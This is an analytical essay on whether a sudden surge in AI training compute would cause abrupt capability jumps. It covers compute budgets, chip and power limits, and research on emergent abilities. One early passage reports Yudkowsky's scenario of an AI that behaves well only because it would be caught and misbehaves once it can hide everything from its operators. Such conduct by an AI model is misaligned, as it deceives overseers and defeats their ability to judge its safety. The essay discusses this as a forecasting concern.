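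Intermediate steps can reveal where a threshold lies, as the uranium pile shows. Below the threshold, the neutron level is proportional to 1 / (1 − k), so its reciprocal falls in a straight line towards zero as k approaches 1. Anyone who knew this could take readings from several smaller piles and work out where the reaction would become self-sustaining. Fermi had calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. But someone who looked only at the neutron level would have seen it rise and level off after every pull of the rod, and might have expected it to level off after the next pull too.

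Yudkowsky doubts that anyone yet understands AI as Fermi understood uranium, so he expects less from the intermediate models. In the debate, he described an AI that can hide most, but not all, of what it does from its operators. It behaves well because it would get caught if it didn't, and the operators conclude that it is safe. A later version that can hide everything no longer has that reason to behave. If he is right, many of the models that a surge skips would have been falsely reassuring.

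A developer could recover some of the lost warning by first training a model with ten times today's compute. This would add about 10% to the cost of the hundredfold run and show what happens halfway up the range on a logarithmic scale. The delay while the developer trained and studied the intermediate model might be a bigger drawback than the expense.

### Brains and the returns to size

The best-known evidence for a threshold is human evolution. It took only a few million years to produce the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who build cities and spacecraft. AI Impacts examined this as an argument for a sudden leap in AI and found it weak, mainly because evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, a reason Christiano also gave.

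AI Impacts also inferred that if someone had bred animals for human-like success, they could probably have produced a somewhat less capable version of a human with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. Progress would then have looked gradual. The group also questioned whether individual intelligence explains human success. Much of that success may come from language, which lets people pass on discoveries. If so, a larger brain is only part of the explanation, and a larger AI model might not reproduce the rest.

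*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply about evolution by asking whether a simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, AI developers might overlook a similarly simple change and then gain a great deal at once when they found it. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a discussion of the post, a commenter answered that such changes must have existed, since humans did evolve. The disagreement is over whether developers looking for useful changes would miss them for long. The post calls its arguments speculative and says they make a very fast change only slightly more likely.

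Yudkowsky instead concludes from the same history that better algorithms made extra brain size more valuable. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms, because evolution could have enlarged the brain much sooner if size had been enough. The brain still grew, even though it now uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra brain tissue had been of little use, more efficient algorithms would have allowed the brain to shrink and save energy.

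He uses this to argue against what he calls the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). With 1,000 units, it gains 6.908. If it adds this gain to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky replies that our ancestors became far more capable without needing exponentially larger brains.

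The evidence from evolution is hard to apply to a surge. A brain four times as large corresponds roughly to a network with four times the parameters. If the training text also grows fourfold, training takes 16 times the compute, which is 1.7 years of growth at 5x a year. OpenAI made a larger jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a fourfold difference in size can't be decisive in itself and would matter only at the right point and with the right algorithms. Scaling laws are more direct evidence of how extra compute affects language models, although they describe average loss and can't rule out a sharp change in a particular ability.

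### Competition with humans

A threshold might also come from the world in which AI operates. An employer may get little value from an AI that is slightly worse than the available workers, but could replace them with one that is slightly better. AI Impacts considered this as a possible reason to expect a jump from AI in particular, since technology seldom overtakes anything as widespread and important as people, but found the argument weak.

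The group answered that there is no single point at which AI becomes competitive, because humans differ greatly in skill and AI's advantage over them varies by task. Even where AI does a job badly, people can often use it for the parts it does well. The group would reconsider if human abilities turned out to span a very narrow range on some measure that matters everywhere.

This reply is a good argument against expecting a sudden change while progress stays on trend, but a weaker one against expecting a surge to cause one. Suppose AI overtakes people at different tasks at different times, spread evenly over the next ten years of compute growth. In a normal year, it would overtake them at 10% of the tasks. A hundredfold surge would bring 29% at once. If all the tasks shared one threshold, the surge would instead have a 29% chance of taking AI past people at all of them. With variation among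 people and tasks, the outcome is no longer all or nothing, but a large surge is nearly certain to have a noticeable effect. This example doesn't cover how quickly employers would act on it.

### Whether spending arrives first

AI Impacts also discussed thresholds in a technology's value. For example, boats can improve gradually for years and then suddenly become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied, as it did with its example of fast bullets, that if people can see a large payoff ahead, they will spend more to reach it early, until the extra cost uses up much of the gain.

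AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which brought an enormous jump in explosive power for their weight but no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar. Even so, a country facing nuclear weapons for the first time would care more about their power than about what they had cost.

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* applies similar reasoning to AI. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world and earn huge profits. The present trend roughly fits this description, since the compute used in the largest training run doubles about every six months. A hundredfold surge would not fit, because the model before it would have had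 a hundredth of the compute, and nobody would have raised the sums in between.

AI Impacts allows for this exception in its reply to the argument from brain size, where it says that a leap would make sense if "the opportunity to use more hardware and get outsized results started existing suddenly". It knew of no particular reason to expect that, but a government that decides to fund a single project would create such an opportunity. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if people who had only ever spent $100 billion on AI research spent $1 trillion in a single year.

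He similarly explained AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Individual programmers had set the previous records, and then a large laboratory entered the field. He still estimated that such a jump was worth only a few years of progress. Yudkowsky thinks such cases are common because investors often neglect the approach that turns out to matter. For example, spending on the Wright brothers' aircraft was a tiny part of what the world was spending on better ways to travel.

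*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives another reason to expect gradual progress in a well-funded field. Researchers divide the work into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one rarely moves the whole field, either because other problems still hold it back or because it is one contribution among many. The paper considers threshold effects the most convincing argument for a jump, but expects them to have little impact because other technologies also have thresholds and seldom advance abruptly. A surge in compute differs from a breakthrough on one problem because it increases an input that most of the work uses. A lack of data or practical experience could still limit progress.

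The reply that spending arrives first also depends on investors knowing where the payoff is. Suppose a training run that costs 100 times as much as today's has a 10% chance of producing a model worth 100 times as much, and otherwise produces one worth the same. The expected value is only about 11 times that of today's model, so no company seeking a profit would pay for the run. Companies would not cross the threshold until ordinary growth or cheaper computing made the attempt worthwhile. A government with military reasons to take the risk might pay anyway, and it would have a 10% chance of an abrupt gain that companies had not already achieved.

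## How large a surge is still possible, and how long it takes to deliver

A government willing to take that gamble would still have to obtain the chips. How far it could outspend companies depends on how much they already spend, which is far more now than when researchers first estimated the limit.

### A 20,000-fold gap

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long AI experiments could keep growing before nobody could pay for the next one. The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by DeepMind, which Carey estimated had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. He assumed that the richest buyer, the US government, could spend at most 1% of annual GDP on one experiment, or $200 billion, which was 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero.

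The compute used in the largest experiments was then doubling every 3.5 months, or growing 10.8x a year. At that rate, an immediate 20,000-fold jump would have been worth 4.2 gross years (ln 20,000 / ln 10.8). At today's 5x a year, the same jump would be worth 6.2.

Carey calculated that ordinary growth would close the gap in five to six years, when costs would reach $200 billion. Costs were rising a little more slowly than compute because chip prices were falling. For companies, he assumed a limit of $20 billion, similar to the annual research budgets of Amazon and Google, and costs would reach it in about four years. He warned that growth might stop sooner. It did slow down, and eight years later the largest runs cost $500 million to $1 billion.

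But total spending has far exceeded what Carey expected of companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google alone plans $195 billion to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026. That is as much as Carey thought the US government might spend on one experiment.

### A national project on the scale of Apollo

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated the largest training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027. It assumed the government would bring private AI chips into one project and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak (0.4%, or about $122 billion a year today) or as the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.8%, or about $244 billion). Carey's figure for the Manhattan Project was nearly 1%, but the passage he quotes compares three years of spending with one year of GDP.

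Berg and Ho's first estimate starts from the money:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and each year it buys 1.3x more. The three years together buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or about 4 times as much as the first year alone.
3. The resulting chips can perform 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles that.
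4. Running them for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second estimate is based on chip supply. If Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend, the project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is between the two estimates. It is 500 times the compute they estimate for Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time, and about 10,000 times the compute for GPT-4.

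Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 2.9 years before the end of 2027. If compute grows 4x a year, a 500-fold increase over Grok 3 equals 4.5 years of growth (ln 500 / ln 4). Subtracting the 2.9 years leaves a net gain of 1.6 years, close to Berg and Ho's conclusion that the project would put compute about two years ahead. At 5x a year, the increase equals 3.9 years of growth, and the net gain is 1.0 year.

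By the end of 2027, ordinary growth alone would make the largest training run 56 times the size of Grok 3's if runs grow 4x a year, or 106 times if they grow 5x. The national project's run would therefore be only nine times as large as the largest ordinary run at 4x growth, or five times at 5x. If algorithms also improve 3x a year and the project uses the latest ones, its model would be 0.9 years ahead at 4x growth, or 0.6 years at 5x. If the project finished a year late, it would have no lead at 5x growth.

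### Spending in 2026

Private spending on AI has since overtaken spending on the Apollo programme. Fitzgerald puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, about three times Berg and Ho's $244 billion figure for an Apollo-sized budget. Some of that money is for things other than AI, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI alone is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to 3% of US GDP. An Apollo-sized budget would increase that by only about a quarter.

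How large a surge is still possible depends on which kind of spending it multiplies. The table compares several kinds with Carey's limit of 1% of US GDP, now about $305 billion. The data for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the figure for OpenAI is what Epoch AI says the company has committed to spend in 2026.

| Spending | Present level | Possible increase before reaching 1% of US GDP |
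|---|---|---|
| Chip time for one of the largest runs | $0.5 billion to $1 billion | 305x to 610x |
| Anthropic's compute, per year | about $40 billion | 8x |
| OpenAI's compute, per year | about $50 billion | 6x |
| Four companies' capital spending, per year | $720 billion to $740 billion | none |

A hundredfold rise in Anthropic's compute spending would bring it to about $4 trillion a year. That is 13% of US GDP and four times what the world now invests in AI.

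A hundredfold increase in one run looks affordable by comparison, at about $50 billion, but the developer needs all the chips at once. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a chip similar to the H100 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At $3, $50 billion would rent seven million of these chips for 100 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

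Companies may also struggle to keep raising their spending. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the rating agency Moody's expects five large US cloud companies and CoreWeave, a smaller one, to spend over $800 billion in 2026, but that their cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the year to June. In a November survey of fund managers cited in PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

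Others expect the growth to continue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. The research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud providers to rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If that happens, a government will have even less room to outspend these companies.

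### Four ways to enlarge one run

A developer can make its largest training run bigger by spending new money, pooling chips with other developers, taking chips away from experiments and customers, or running it for longer.

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI, so a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's share of GDP would buy 3.2 or 6.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Adding the new data centres to OpenAI's capacity would multiply its chips by only 1.5 to 2.3.

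Pooling several companies' compute would allow a larger surge. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory add up to roughly 35–45%. Combining all five would give about three times what OpenAI had alone, though Berg and Ho earlier estimated four to five times. A project that took over every AI chip in the world would have only seven to ten times as much compute as OpenAI had.

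A developer could also make its final training run larger by cancelling its experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A 100-day run can use at most 27% of a year's compute, even if it occupies every research chip. The final run could therefore be at most 2.9 times as large at OpenAI, 2.2 times at Z.ai and 1.2 times at MiniMax (27% divided by each share).

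Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Research, training and internal use took at least 66%, and free access made up the rest. Cutting off every user would give research up to 1.5 times as much compute, but it would also end a business that brought in $16.3 billion in those six months.

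The last option is a longer run. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about 8.6 months is a mistake (the uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months), because the developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods. A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose a run of L years has to finish on a certain date. Methods improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x. Because ln(3 × 1.35) is 1.4, starting L years before the finish reduces the value of each day of training by a factor of e^(−1.4L). The run's effective compute is then proportional to

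L × e^(−1.4L)

Effective compute is largest when the length of the run, L, is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies its operations by 2.6, but its effective compute by only 1.4.

| Way to enlarge the run | Multiplier for training compute |
|---|---|
| One year of new money at 0.4% to 0.8% of US GDP | 1.5x to 2.3x |
| Pooling five developers' chips | 3x to 5x |
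| Cancelling experiments | 1.2x to 2.9x |
| Cutting off customers | up to 1.5x |
| Extending a 100-day run to 8.6 months | 2.6x |
| Everything together | about 11x to 70x |

The combined figure is less than the product of the rows because new chips add to the pool instead of multiplying it. At a growth rate of 5x a year, the combined 11x to 70x is worth 1.5 to 2.6 gross years. Pooling and new money together, without the other rows, would give 3.5x to 6.3x, or about one gross year.

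A count of the available chips suggests that a larger surge than this may be possible. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025 and expects the total to roughly triple in 2026. If the five developers have 40% of that total, they will have the equivalent of about 19 million H100s by the end of 2026. Running all of them for 100 days would supply 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the informal estimate for a leading model of 2026. The table's figures imply that the same run could be at most 22 times larger than usual. Either final runs now use a smaller share of compute than they did in 2024, or outsiders underestimate the size of the latest runs.

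Even on the more generous count, a hundredfold jump in late 2026 would require nearly all the compute of the five best-equipped developers.

### Chips, prices and power

Factories can't quickly make more chips for a surge. The supply of fast memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Key4biz reports that buyers have already booked almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028.

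Companies also sign contracts for computing capacity years in advance. Anthropic's deals total about $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and some run into the 2030s. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. A new buyer would have to outbid these customers, or a government could take the capacity by law.

Prices are rising even without a surge. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had gone up by about 30% in 2026. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that more expensive components are raising the price of AI server racks too. Anthropic says it typically pays more for compute it needs at short notice.

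But higher chip prices reduce the gain from a surge by surprisingly little. At growth of 5x a year, doubling prices takes 0.43 years off the gain (ln 2 / ln 5), less than a six-month delay would. A 30% rise takes off 0.16 years.

Prices matter more if there are no spare chips, because paying more then only changes who gets the existing ones. The developer behind the surge would take compute from other developers, which would shrink their training runs and widen its lead over them.

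Power could cause a longer delay. Berg and Ho calculated that their 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought a national project could get this much power, since US companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 30 gigawatts. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year, but even two years of that progress across all the chips would only cut this to 15 gigawatts. The difference may come from their assumption of 40% utilisation, because a chip that performs 40% of its peak operations doesn't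 necessarily use only 40% of its full power.

Fifteen gigawatts is well above the planned gas capacity. A new grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to Moody's, so several US projects are trying to build their own power plants. Ordinary growth already runs into construction delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late.

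### Construction and trial runs

Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer must wait as its compute grows. The table gives the total value of the developer's compute, which is much more than the cost of using it for one run.

| What the developer must do | Value of its compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
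| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to delivery. At a growth rate of 5x a year, the increase buys 1.4 years of progress, so the net gain is only 0.4 years. If algorithms also improve 3x a year and the project uses the latest ones, the net gain falls to 0.3 years.

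Buying the seven million chips for a $50 billion run would cost several times $50 billion. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, puts the full cost of a site with 100,000 H100s at $4 billion to $5 billion. Its figures for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips imply about half that cost for the same computing power. Seven million H100-equivalents would therefore cost roughly $150 billion to $350 billion. If the chips took two years to arrive, a hundredfold surge would still end up a net 0.9 years ahead of the present trend. If they had to wait four or five years for a new chip factory, the surge would fall behind the trend, although the trend could hardly continue that long without new factories either. To move faster, a project would have to take over chips that already exist or that manufacturers have already promised to others.

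These waiting times come from past projects, and a determined buyer can sometimes build faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Epoch AI thinks each tenfold increase might add as little as four months to the wait, which would leave a net gain of 1.1 years out of every 1.4.

A government could also avoid the delay caused by private investors, who usually prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, to see whether each stage pays off. Investors reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

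Even a government would need trial runs. Problems that are harmless in a small run can ruin a large one, so developers test their methods at intermediate sizes first. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A developer scaling up 500-fold from an earlier run, in equal steps of about eightfold, would need two trial runs before the final one. If each trial took 100 days, the two would use more than half of the one net year that Berg and Ho's project gains at 5x a year. The developer could save some of that time by starting the trials on the first chips to arrive while builders finished the rest of the site.

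### Borrowing from later growth

A surge may use up growth that would otherwise have come later. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55x a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the second sum is implausible unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once spending stops rising, growth comes only from cheaper computing, at about 1.4x a year. The essay's projected 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

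One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because chip production would keep expanding and Nvidia would have to accept lower profits. They estimated growth of 1.56x a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. On either estimate, growth would be much slower than it is now.

Suppose no developer can ever spend more than a hundred times today's budget on one training run. Compute grows 5x a year, of which 1.4x comes from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending. One developer jumps to the maximum budget today and stays there, while everyone else continues on trend.

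| Years after the surge | Developer's lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 0.5 years |
| 3.6 | none |

After 3.6 years, the others also reach the maximum budget, and from then on everyone's runs are the same size. The surge has made compute growth happen earlier without adding to it. The first developer's compute jumps enormously, then grows unusually slowly for years.

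The outcome is different if only the surging developer can afford such a large budget. Suppose private companies have to stop at ten times today's level of spending, while a government spends a hundred times today's level. The companies would reach their limit after 1.8 years and then have to wait for computing to get cheaper. They would match the size of the government's first run 6.8 years from today.

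## Whether abilities appear gradually or abruptly as compute grows

Economic or strategic value can jump at a threshold even when abilities improve smoothly. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether language models' abilities also appear suddenly as the models grow. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much extra compute it takes for an ability to appear.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

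In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected results for several model families, plotted scores against training compute, and looked for curves that stayed near random guessing and then rose well above it. Nobody could have predicted such a rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

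"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appeared abruptly as compute grew. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until it reached 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

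The flat part of such a curve can be misleading. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

Some training techniques also helped only large models. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, and improved performance only when training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. But other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions too. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better data, for example, can lower it.

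### How scoring can produce a jump

Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. At p = 50% this is 0.1%, so the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test. At 80% it is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Steady improvement on the parts therefore looks like a long period of near-zero scores followed by a sudden rise.

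Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most reported jumps arise in this way. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on addition and multiplication. Accuracy on four- or five-digit answers jumped at the largest sizes when the whole answer had to be right, but the same outputs improved smoothly with size when they counted the number of wrong digits instead. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under the strict scoring.

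The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option most likely. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. They could also create apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

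Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that still scored at chance. But they thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because many occurred on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the new metrics fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

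Schaeffer and colleagues' own formula shows a limit of the explanation. If the loss on each part falls as a power of training compute, C, an answer with L parts is fully correct with probability

exp(−L × k / C^α)

where k and α are constants. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz function, the S-shaped curve that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses to explain why benchmark scores look S-shaped. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% requires the quantity in brackets to shrink by a factor of 22, which takes 1.34 / α orders of magnitude of compute. The length of the answer drops out. A longer answer moves the transition to larger models, but doesn't make it narrower on a logarithmic scale.

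The transition would take 27 orders of magnitude more compute if errors fell with the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for average loss. Fitting it into a hundredfold increase requires an exponent of at least 0.67. So if a task does go from failure to success within a hundredfold increase in compute, the model's errors on that task must be falling much faster than its average loss. Strict scoring can keep this improvement from showing up in the scores until late, but it can't cause the improvement.

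The metric also matters to users because a program with one wrong line may not run. The rise from 11% to 60% is therefore a real change for someone who needs the whole program. Schaeffer and colleagues' result gives developers a better way to predict such a change, by measuring accuracy on the program's parts.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

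On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but was still no better than if the model had given all four options equal probability.

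Past the turning point, scores climbed gradually rather than leaping, but the scores of models before that point still didn't indicate that a climb was coming. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text, because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not have any further turning points.

Random variation between training runs explains other jumps. A training run starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. Most studies train only one model of each size, which makes it impossible to distinguish the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly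 succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A developer who trained only one model of each size would instead see a sudden jump if one run failed and the run at the next size succeeded. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the creators of BIG-Bench had proposed separate scores for sudden and steady improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task, some seeds produced a sudden jump and others produced steady improvement.

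The two groups remained under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so strict scoring didn't cause them. There was also a real size threshold. The smallest models never succeeded, and the first successes appeared abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the components that decide which earlier tokens to use). However, this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

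Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, randomly reset the final layers of each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies failed to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero on MMLU, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version retrained on the same mixture scored around 25% or higher.

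Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what happens inside a model when an ability appears. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a set of public models with saved copies from throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

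Within one training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps, and at step 50,000 another 1,000 steps adds only 2% more compute. The jump came when several attention heads learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

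A skill can therefore appear almost at once in a single run, while the average over many skills and runs improves smoothly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly attributes many reported jumps partly to metrics or mixtures of tasks, but accepts others as real transitions. The most relevant finding for a surge is that larger models acquire skills more reliably. When a model is far above the size at which a skill first becomes possible, whether it learns that skill depends much less on the random seed.

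### Predicting an ability before it appears

If developers could predict these transitions, the results of a surge would be less uncertain. Howe (2026) tried to predict one in very small models in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. He trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an invented language, changing only the random seed, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. This happened between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. An attention head that attends to the previous token always formed first, typically 975 steps earlier, and the step at which it formed predicted when the ability would appear. Training loss gave only about 50 steps' warning.

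The signal could also mislead. Howe designed a second language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, then trained ten models that couldn't acquire the copying ability. The head still formed in all ten. Requiring the model's behaviour to improve early, in addition to the head forming, removed these false alarms.

Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared after the warning sign, with about 19% more training. That is too little notice to help a developer decide whether to start a run a hundred times larger. During the run, the warning could give the developer time to pause, but only for abilities whose warning signs researchers already know. Howe limits his claims to small models and abilities of this kind.

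Another approach is to look for abilities that smaller models already have but don't show. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that fine-tuning can bring out such abilities. A developer could fine-tune today's model on a worrying task before committing to a much larger model.

Benchmark scores are easier to predict once models have started to improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of pre-training compute, with 98% of models scoring below it. The curves also held for later models on four benchmarks, where 96% to 100% scored below them. But Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only over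 the same range of compute, so this doesn't test whether the curves would predict scores for a training run a hundred times larger.

The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models follows similar curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes pass rates that rise slowly at first, then steeply, and finally level off as compute grows. Its curve fits were more stable without data from the earliest part of training, but that is the only data a developer has before a steep rise.

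### Small errors in long tasks

Long tasks resemble the ten-part answer but can have thousands of parts. If a model completes each step with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 50% gives

50% task length = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
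| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a model's accuracy on single steps rose from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a single-step benchmark would rise by less than one point, but it could do tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones.

They then tested how well models perform a task when told exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

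All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, was getting fewer than half of its totals right. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size didn't seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law.

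The errors also made further errors more likely, whereas under the formula every step is equally reliable. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's record of earlier turns, it made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

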